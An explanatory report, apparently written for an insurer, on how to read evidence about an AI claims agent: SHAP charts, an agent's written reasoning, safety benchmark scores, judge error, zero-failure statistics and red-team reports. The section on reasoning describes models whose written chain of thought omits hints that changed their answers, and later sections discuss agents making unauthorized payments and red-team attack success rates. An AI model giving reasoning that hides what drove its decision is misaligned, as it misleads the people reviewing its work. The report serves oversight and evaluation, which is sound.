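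A low bar for postcode is also weak evidence of fairness. If the model has both a postcode and a sales region, which carry much of the same information, the chart may split the credit between them, making both look minor. If ethnicity isn't one of the model's features, the chart will have no bar for it, even if other features act as proxies. The chart also doesn't include error rates, so it couldn't show the gap in false positives between groups A and B.

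The chart also doesn't show whether the model is right. The Shapley formula doesn't include whether a claim was actually fraudulent, so SHAP produces an explanation whose credits add up even when the score is wrong.

### Eleven data scientists and a faulty dataset

Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists, the people most likely to know all this, use the knowledge in practice. Six of the eleven participants worked with a generalized additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

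The researchers had built four of the six common problems into the data, and they raised the other two through questions:

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
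| Can 20 misclassified people show how to improve the model? | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem. Most of the successes came from the two problems that the researchers asked about fairly directly. Participants had 44 chances between them to notice the four problems hidden in the data, and they did so 11 times.

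The participants didn't feel they were struggling. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant, who was rightly suspicious about age, ran a separate statistical test, became more confident when it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" But the test was bound to agree because it used the same faulty data.

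Popularity also reassured people. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted they didn't fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed there was a reason for showing them. The two participants who felt that the charts had explained nothing relied on the tools least. One of them asked how anyone could read the size of a feature's effect off the SHAP chart without "some sort of calipers".

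### Charts that nobody could quite read

In a larger follow-up survey that tested the same things, Kaur and colleagues asked 197 respondents what the axes on the charts meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the charts that explain a single prediction, and another 16.4% were partly right. For charts that rank features over a whole dataset, like the one in the seller's file, 1.9% were accurate. About half repeated the axis title, and most of the rest got it wrong, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions.

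The axis is hard to understand because, for many models, SHAP gives the credits in log-odds instead of probabilities. A credit of 1 then raises a 10% chance of fraud to about 23%, but a 50% chance to about 73%, so bars of equal length can mean different changes in probability. The charts didn't explain this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) argues more generally that readers are not solely to blame for misunderstandings, because explanations are selective and may omit what people need to interpret them.

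Respondents also expected too much of the charts. When asked how they would use them, some listed tasks that no such tool could do, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias. One respondent concluded from a ranking that ethnicity and gender had little effect on the model. The same person thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit, which is plausible but not supported by anything in the chart.

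As an experiment, the survey showed about half its respondents scrambled charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready to deploy as the other respondents did and were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data or the model. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave the model a high rating for deployment. Each group had only about 50 people, too few to rule out a small difference. Still, anyone who relied on the charts should have decided differently when the charts made no sense. Many respondents explained their rating by citing experience or intuition instead.

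GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, found the work less demanding, and lost more confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled. The simple and complex models were both right about 90% of the time. When performance is this close, an insurer has a good reason to prefer the model that is easier to read.

People who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to deploy the model, as were people with more machine-learning experience. People who found the explanations reasonable were more willing. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and some of the related correlations are weak, such as the one between experience and confidence in the model (−0.27).

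*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) gives better evidence for the link between understanding and doubt. It tested five kinds of explanation chart, including SHAP, on non-experts, using models known to be biased. The better people understood a chart, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the model. Redesigning the charts to make them easier to understand also reduced trust, so the link appears to be causal. A clear explanation of a good model would presumably not reduce trust in the same way. But if a chart makes everyone who sees it more comfortable, it is worth checking whether they understood it.

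### Does expertise help?

Kaur and colleagues found that people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Naqvi and colleagues looked more closely at experience by watching 12 experts and 11 novices work with SHAP. Participants explored a model that predicts which passengers survived the Titanic, then answered ten multiple-choice questions, many of them about the charts.

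The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The novices studied each chart closely and went back to it before answering, while the experts looked at one example, skimmed the rest and relied more on what they already believed about the data.

The experts were more cautious in other ways. They asked how SHAP calculated its values, wrote their own code to check its results, and complained about the quality of the data. Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth and build stories around it. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, and was reassured when a single prediction seemed to fit. In fact, women were more likely to survive. The novice may have misspoken, but an expert who began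 with the history of the ship would probably have noticed the mistake.

Cautious experts weren't always right, though. Several saw signs that the model had learned too much from unusual cases and took this as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two correctly blamed the data and the model and recognized that the charts had helped reveal the problem.

The labels "expert" and "novice" also need some caution. The researchers set a cutoff of 67% on a test of AI literacy, then moved people between groups if an interview suggested their score was misleading. They describe such cases as rare, but seven of the eleven novices scored above the cutoff and one expert scored well below it. No participant was older than 30, and half the experts had less than a year and a half of work experience. The findings may therefore apply better to people early in their careers than to veteran fraud analysts.

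Training seems to help a little. Some novices who found the more complex charts confusing at first got better at reading them within a session of a little over an hour. But participants in both studies had tutorials, and most people in Kaur and colleagues' survey still couldn't say what an axis meant. Teaching people to read the chart is probably easier than getting them to remember to ask where the data came from and whether the model should be using a feature at all, and the chart doesn't prompt either question. Designers can try to slow readers down at the right moment, but busy readers have an incentive to click through.

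### What happens to actual decisions

For an insurer, the most relevant study is probably the one by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, because some of its participants review fraud for a living. Its 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky, using cases from five datasets that included real financial transactions. They always saw the model's score, and on most cases they also saw one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation. The screen layout never changed, so the researchers could compare the explanations with each other and with no explanation.

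None of the eight explanations reliably made people more accurate, but three substantially increased their confidence. People were more likely to make mistakes when the model's score was wrong. Being a professional analyst made no clear difference to accuracy. The explanations that people found clearest were not the ones that most increased their confidence, and the technical measures that researchers use to rate explanations didn't predict which ones people would find clear.

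Five of the paper's seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little commercial reason to want this result. The experiment was short, and analysts might get more out of the same explanations after using them for months. Some people also want explanations for reasons other than accuracy. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires, experts called SHAP charts confusing and potentially misleading, but some thought a customer could use one to contest a decision, because it gives them at least some idea of what to question. That is a good reason for an insurer to keep the chart, but it isn't evidence that the chart will help staff catch the fraud model's mistakes.

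### The agent's written reasoning

None of the seller's six items explains the agent's own decisions. But many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and the insurer may be able to read it in a log. Before paying a claim, the agent might write that the damage fits a burst pipe, that the policy covers burst pipes and that the repair quote is under $500. This written reasoning is much easier to read than a SHAP chart and looks like a complete explanation. Staff who review the agent's work may have little other information to judge it by.

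SHAP calculates its credits from the model's scores, so within its assumptions they describe the model. Written reasoning, often called a "chain of thought", is text from the same language model that produces the decision. This text influences the decision because the model generates each word partly from the words before it. But other details in the claim file can also influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

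Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model got to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information in the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning. A common test is to add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Studies from 2023 and 2025 found that this happens often. The hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites later work that found unfaithful reasoning in more natural settings too.

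In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no hints. They cut off a model's reasoning on a math problem after each step. From each cut, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. If adding a step makes that answer much more likely, the step was important.

While solving one geometry problem, the model wrote two nearly identical sentences about whether it had made a mistake. The first made no difference. After the second, it found a sign error, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not have told from the two sentences which one mattered.

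Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. More capable models did better than a simple baseline, but remained far below the best score that the noise in the measurements would allow. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the original answer was wrong, and much less when it was right. This suggests that the text only partly reveals which steps mattered. The experiments used only math problems and small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the numbers don't carry over to a claims agent. More reassuringly, Du and colleagues cite work which found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. An agent that has to add up six invoices probably does use the sums it writes down, but it is much less clear whether it uses its sentence about the claimant seeming honest.

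### How people read the reasoning

Even unfaithful reasoning could be useful if it helped people spot wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates and hard science questions that most of them couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none:

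| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw arguments for and against an answer rejected wrong answers most often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points between groups could be chance.

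More worryingly, when people said that the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it got its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged more accurately. Feeling helped may have made them careless, or they may have called the reasoning helpful because they already agreed with it. In either case, the explanation they most often rated as helpful was the one-sided argument. A different model had written it afterwards, so it could not have helped them understand how the first model got its answer.

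Other studies give more reason for hope. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people also had evidence to check the model's answers against. Explanations didn't make them rely on the model too much, and some of them used the evidence to recognize persuasive explanations as misleading. The science students had nothing to check against, but a claims reviewer does if the screen shows the agent's reasoning alongside the policy, the invoices and a record of what the agent did.

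A deployer may not get the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the full text, and that some Anthropic models left it out by default. If the insurer's agent runs on such a model, the log may contain a summary written by another model, and the insurer should find out whether it is reading a summary or the original reasoning.

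The insurer can also test the reasoning without seeing inside the model. It could take one claim, add a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a note that the claimant knows a regional manager, and run each version 20 times in a test environment. Suppose the agent pays 9 times without the note and 18 times with it, but cites only burst pipes in every explanation. The insurer would then know that the note affected the decision and that the agent's reasoning had left it out. If the agent paid equally often in both cases, the insurer would have evidence only about that note on that claim, and would still need to test others.

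## Reading a benchmark score or pass rate

Two of the seller's items summarize many tests. The agent passed 97% of 1,000 safety prompts, as scored by a model judge, and made no unauthorized payment in 300 simulated claims. Percentages are more familiar than SHAP charts, but a pass rate depends on who wrote the prompts, what they counted as a pass and how often the scorer was wrong. Even an agent with a perfect test record could still fail surprisingly often.

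### How a safety benchmark is built

AILuminate, a public benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, shows what goes into such a score. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, developed it, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0.

The benchmark's developers first defined 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and "specialized advice", and wrote rules for which answers are acceptable. They then paid three suppliers to write most of the 24,000 prompts. Half the prompts are for practice, and the other half make up the official test, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that AI developers can't tune their systems to it. Some prompts ask openly for something harmful and others use a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher, but none imitates an expert attacker.

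Testers send each prompt to the chatbot as a separate conversation, and a panel of language models classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not. The score is the percentage of answers classified as breaking them. MLCommons doesn't say which models are on the panel, because a developer could use the same ones to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score for a product that isn't perfectly safe.

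Most buyers will see a grade instead. "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or less. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference score, which comes from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A chatbot that breaks the rules at most half as often as the reference is "Very Good", and one that breaks them at least three times as often is "Poor". The seller's agent failed 3% of its prompts, which would be "Very Good" if the reference had failed 6% of the same prompts and "Poor" if it had failed 1%.

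The scoring rules matter just as much. Under AILuminate's rules, financial, medical or legal advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and scorers ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot could wrongly tell a claimant that their policy doesn't cover burst pipes and still pass if it also suggested asking a professional. This is a reasonable way to compare general chatbots, since nobody could check all the advice they give. But an insurer cares a great deal whether the advice is true, and it can't learn that from a pass.

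### Where the 30 failures are

A 97% pass rate on 1,000 prompts means 30 failures, but the percentage doesn't show what they have in common. If the prompts cover 12 hazards equally, there are about 83 for each. If all 30 failures were about privacy, the agent would have failed more than a third of the privacy prompts.

The failures may also differ in severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

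A pass rate also gives every prompt equal weight, although some situations are much more common than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends a simple correction for tests in which the right response is to refuse:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{how common such requests are}$$

One of its examples is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting these rates by how often each topic comes up in real conversations, the paper estimates about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hate.

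For the insurer, this could easily reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose the first agent accepts all 10 of the inflated repair invoices among the 1,000 prompts and fails 20 prompts on other topics, for a score of 97%. If 2% of the insurer's 200,000 claims a year come with an inflated invoice, that agent would mishandle 4,000 claims a year. A second agent that failed 30 prompts about homemade weapons would also score 97%, but claimants may never ask it about weapons.

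Some risks won't be in the benchmark. The same review found that 81% of the benchmarks use prepared prompts or triggers to test only risks their designers had already identified. Only 34% list the risks they leave out. An insurer can at least ask the seller for all 1,000 prompts, or for a list of topics with the number of prompts and failures for each.

### A judge that misses failures

Suppose careful human readers checked all 1,000 answers and found 50 failures, so the true failure rate is 5%. The seller's model judge flags 60% of these failures and no good answers. It therefore reports 30 failures, and the seller advertises a 97% pass rate.

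In general, if $f$ is the true failure rate, $s$ is the share of failures that the judge catches and $a$ is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the judge will report a failure rate of

$$r = s f + a(1 - f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{r - a}{s - a}$$

If a judge catches 60% of failures and never flags a good answer, a reported failure rate of 3% means a true rate of 5%. If the judge instead catches every failure but wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the same 3% means a true rate of only about 1%.

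When failures are rare, a judge's high overall agreement with people is very weak evidence that it can find those failures, though a seller might cite it to reassure the insurer. In the first case, the judge was right about all 950 good answers and 30 of the 50 failures, so it agreed with the human readers 98% of the time. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 95% of the time.

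Reading the 30 answers the judge flagged wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the 20 failures it missed are among the 970 answers it passed. If someone at the insurer read 200 of those 970, chosen at random, they would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missed failure. They would need to read more to estimate how many the judge had missed.

Confidence intervals don't account for the judge's scoring errors. For 30 failures in 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 4%, which doesn't include the true rate of 5%. The interval reflects chance in the choice of prompts, but it is calculated as if the judge scored every response correctly. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

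Ghosh and colleagues consider judging mistakes the largest source of error they have observed in AILuminate. They designed the panel of judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which means it wrongly flags many safe ones. The same panel evaluates the reference models, which limits the effect on grades, but the remaining uncertainty can span more than one grade. A seller that runs its own benchmark has a commercial reason to prefer a judge that passes unsafe answers over one that flags safe ones.

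### No failures in 300 claims

The insurer may not need a model judge for the simulated claims, because an ordinary program can check whether the agent paid more than $500. Even if the program works perfectly and finds no unauthorized payments, the insurer can't conclude that the agent never makes one.

If the agent makes an unauthorized payment with probability $p$ on each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance of getting through 300 claims without one is $(1-p)^{300}$. Statisticians usually find the upper limit for $p$ by setting this chance to 5%:

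$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

The "rule of three" says that after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 2,000 unauthorized payments a year.

That is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But 300 trials are too few to reliably distinguish zero from a moderately serious problem. If the agent made an unauthorized payment on one claim in 1,000, or 200 a year, it would still have a 74% chance of no failures in 300 trials. To bring the upper limit down to 20 a year, the seller would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

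The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the insurer's claims. Testers often save work by writing a few scenarios and varying the details. If the 300 claims are 30 scenarios, each repeated with ten different names, and the agent treats every version alike, the insurer has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 10%, or 20,000 payments a year. If all the simulated claimants were honest, the insurer learns little about how the agent handles claimants who lie, however many trials were run. But if the testers deliberately chose unusually hard claims, the real failure rate could be far below the limit.

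The upper limit also depends on the definition of "unauthorized". If the program looks only for payments above $500, and these make up 60% of all unauthorized payments, the limit rises from 2,000 a year to about 3,300. An agent can also go wrong at many steps within a single claim, so small failure rates add up.

### Safety, or general ability?

More trials and a better judge would make the result more accurate, but not necessarily a better measure of safety. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of harmlessness, were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% used convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they were easy to get. For instance, a math benchmark may borrow questions from an exam that forbids calculators.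 The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid for claims about logical reasoning. They also think scores have probably risen partly because of contamination, meaning that models saw the test questions, or similar ones, during training. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. A safety score has the same weaknesses if the seller's developers trained the agent on the benchmark's prompts, or if a reader takes the agent's refusal of harmful requests as proof that it is safe with money.

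The review covered papers from leading conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. The reviewers also had to make some difficult judgments. When two of them assessed the same papers, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

An earlier paper had raised a more specific worry, that safety benchmarks might mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this by collecting the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, math and reasoning. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and put every column on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find $\mathrm{PC}_1$, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model gets a single capability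 score:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' test results. Ren and colleagues then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also ranked highest on various safety benchmarks.

Scores on two common tests of "alignment" often rose with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model rates conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore get a better alignment score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

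One objection is that these two tests measure how much people like a model's answers, so their results are weak evidence about tests of, for example, weapons advice. Ren and colleagues agree that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, so they want designers to report the correlation for each new one. A test scored by coin flips would have a correlation of about zero, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues also point out.

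The insurer might reasonably not care whether an agent makes fewer mistakes because of safety research or because it is smarter. The reason matters more if a smarter agent is also better at something harmful, or if the seller uses the score to show that its safety work worked. The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now old, so the exact correlations are mainly of historical interest.

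Ren and colleagues concentrated on discriminant validity, but the later *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also examines convergent validity. Scores on benchmarks for the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than scores on benchmarks for different abilities (discriminant validity). Convergent validity seems to be a problem for safety tests too, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed widely about the same answers.

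### What product teams do

People who build products with language models know many of these problems from experience. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then ran a survey in which 182 people answered the questions on language models. The most widely reported problem, at 77%, was that manual testing is common but laborious. About 66% reported that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts to tell a real issue from a random one, and 47% reported that teams chose metrics ad hoc. Fewer than 3% of those invited to take the survey responded, and all the respondents worked for one company.

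Harvey and colleagues found similar frustration with public tools for measuring whether a system demeans or misrepresents social groups. All 12 participants had rejected some of these tools, and no tool had more than one or two users. One participant opened a dataset for measuring gender bias in systems that detect hate speech and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others found wrongly labeled examples in every benchmark they checked. Half of the participants were uncomfortable using public test data because a model might have trained on it.

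Even accurate tools often didn't fit the product. A tool for ordinary chat may not help with a workplace system, so many participants built their own tests from private data. This makes sense for the product, but it leaves outsiders with results from tests they have never seen. One participant's organization wanted something more like a software test than a large benchmark, with "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything".

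Some participants also gave low priority to measuring harms that they didn't know how to fix, since they had limited time and the result wouldn't be useful to them. The same result could be very useful to a buyer, who might decide not to use the product. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish typical scores for known datasets and explain what a score of, say, 0.3 means compared with 0.8. They also want tools that teams can adapt, as long as someone checks that the adapted version is still valid.

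The broadest recent account comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*. In early 2025, they interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, in organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Most used models from other companies and had no dedicated infrastructure for evaluation, so they are probably more like the insurer's seller than like a leading AI lab. The researchers identified ten practices:

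| Practice | Participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Working out what to evaluate | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Turning informal methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
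| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Some participants looked at public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a large standard benchmark on the finished product. One participant called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their purposes. Only three used models to judge outputs.

The participants often chose metrics because colleagues would accept them. One team used the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A participant said the goal was a single number people could understand, even if they didn't know what an F1 score was. Another team chose "groundedness", which measures whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, because colleagues rejected it least.

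Seventeen of the 19 had trouble deciding what to do with their results, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". A low score might come from the model, the instructions, the way the system looks up documents or some combination of these, and the score doesn't show which. In one organization, a participant asked what the team would do if the groundedness score was 0.5. The best answer they got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The participant worried that the team might ignore results it didn't like.

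The insurer could therefore ask what the seller would have done if the agent had scored 90% instead of 97%. A seller with a clear answer, such as delaying the release or lowering the payment limit, has at least treated the score as something that could change a decision.

### How a team replaced its experts

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) watched an evaluation develop instead of relying only on interviews. In 2025, one of the researchers joined a three-person university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. She or he observed about 71 hours of work and had access to the team's messages.

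The team wanted teaching experts to set the standard, so in three workshops, pairs of experts revised the criteria that a model judge would use to score the chatbot. Some found it hard to remember that they were evaluating the criteria, not the chatbot. The experts could see where the judge disagreed with them, but they couldn't change the wording and immediately see new scores, so they made only minor edits.

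The experts then tried rating the chatbot's conversations themselves, but this was too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they thought the workshops had given them a good idea of what the experts would say. They also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the human ones. The technical lead still found the scores inconsistent, because a small addition to the instructions could change them.

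Each of these steps was a sensible way to save time, but someone who reads that the chatbot met "criteria developed with experts" could easily assume that experts checked its answers. Adjusting a judge to match a set of human ratings also makes the two appear to agree more than they would on new conversations, so a team should set aside some rated answers for a final check.

The developers also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead said. Dropping such criteria works for choosing between two models, but it would be dangerous in a safety test. If two claims agents both protected medical records perfectly, the insurer would still want to know if the next version of either one stopped doing so.

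Szymanski and colleagues studied one small university team, which included the researcher. They stopped observing before the chatbot went into long-term use. The study can't show how often companies replace experts this way, but it shows how a careful team can end up doing so without anyone trying to mislead.

### The case for vibe checks

Van der Maden and colleagues see informal "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and judges whether its answers seem right, as a necessary adaptation to systems that are unpredictable and whose questions often have no single correct answer. They don't think teams should abandon intuition in favor of better metrics. A general benchmark can't cover every quality that matters in a particular product, and a person may notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure.

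Vibe checks can also be fairly systematic. A participant working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a huge spreadsheet. Another kept a list of what they liked and disliked about the outputs and turned it into criteria for a language model to apply. The model identified specific strengths and weaknesses, but the participant made the final decision.

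Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three ways to make such work more useful. Teams should decide while designing a product how each part is likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could change. They should record what they observe and meet regularly to update their criteria. When they find a problem, they should change one thing at a time and test again, so they know which change helped.

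The interviews only partly support this view. Only three participants could explain with any clarity what they did in a vibe check. The researchers mostly come from human-computer interaction, a field that values this kind of judgment, and they acknowledge that their background influenced their interpretation. One of their examples also shows the danger of trusting a team's instincts. The developers of a training chatbot saw nothing wrong with its tone until a young Black woman tried it and found it very patronizing.

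Vibe checks are also a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent fails on 1% of claims, someone who tries 20 claims has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. Vibe checks are more useful for discovering which kinds of failure to measure. An experienced claims handler who spends a day with the agent might notice it accepting a photo of the wrong kitchen. The insurer could then build 300 different claims with mismatched photos and see how many the agent pays.

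## Reading a red-team report

The fifth item in the seller's file is a report on two weeks of red teaming that lists no open critical findings. Red teaming began in the military, where one group played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and later spread to computer security.

Red-teamers produce a list of ways they made the system fail, which can include problems nobody had thought to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Developers probably wouldn't have built a benchmark for this before anyone knew it could happen.

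An example in a red-team report shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. Even after the team finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, it may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too.

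### Why finding nothing gives no failure rate

Suppose the seller's testers made 400 attempts to get an unauthorized payment and all of them failed. The insurer can't use the rule of three to conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%, because the attempts are not a random sample of claims. Testers choose what to try, drop ideas that look hopeless and repeat ones that look promising. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

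The testers' attempts may be much harder for the agent than ordinary claims, in which case the real failure rate could be far lower than their results suggest. But the testers may also miss something that claimants do every day. Suppose a certain kind of misleading claim gets past the agent once in 100 tries. A tester who gives up after five tries has a 95% chance of never seeing it fail. If dishonest claimants make 300 such claims in a year, there is a 95% chance that the agent pays at least one.

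Red teams sometimes report a percentage, usually called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the results of a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, doctors can draw conclusions about other patients only if they know which patients the trial represents. If the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and three years for the old one, the two rates would not be comparable.

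Some red teams count an attack as successful if it works on a single try, and others if it works at least once in many tries. An attack that works 5% of the time has a success rate of 5% by the first method, but 92% by the second if the testers try 50 times. A seller could therefore report a large improvement after an update just by allowing fewer tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate measures safety only if testers define which attacks they are sampling from, under what conditions, and what counts as success, and use a judge that makes similar mistakes on every system. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

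Chouldechova and colleagues don't think all red teaming should produce measurements. Much of it serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a problem exists without estimating how common it is. An unsuccessful search is some evidence that people with similar skills, time and access would also struggle to find a problem, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

### The seller's report, line by line

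How much an unsuccessful search is worth depends on details that a one-sentence summary leaves out. Suppose the full report contains these entries:

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Unauthorized payments and leaks of personal data |
| Time | Two weeks |
| Team | Three security specialists, one from outside the company |
| Access | Chat window, on a test copy with simulated payments |
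| Version | 2.3 |
| Severity | Product team made the final ratings |
| Findings | 14, including 2 critical |
| Status | No critical finding open |

The testers didn't check whether the agent wrongly rejects valid claims. They also used only the chat window, so they may have learned nothing about how the agent handles invoices and photos that arrive by email. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name important risks that the team knew it had not tested.

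**Time.** Three people working for two weeks would put in about 240 hours if they worked full-time, but only 60 if each spent two hours a day. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed varied far more. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release.

**Team.** Security specialists may not know how people pad a claim for water damage. An experienced fraud investigator might have found different problems in the same two weeks. Microsoft's red team has repeatedly brought in outside experts to judge content that neither its own staff nor a language model could assess.

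**Access and version.** Ahmad and colleagues list four stages at which testers can get access to a system, from an early model without safeguards to the product already in customers' hands. Only tests at the last stage fully represent the safety of the product in use, but they come too late to prevent the first harm. The insurer should check whether it is buying version 2.3 and whether the test copy had the same safeguards and tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks that work on a model alone may not work on a complete product, and testers who ignore the rest of the product will probably miss important weaknesses.

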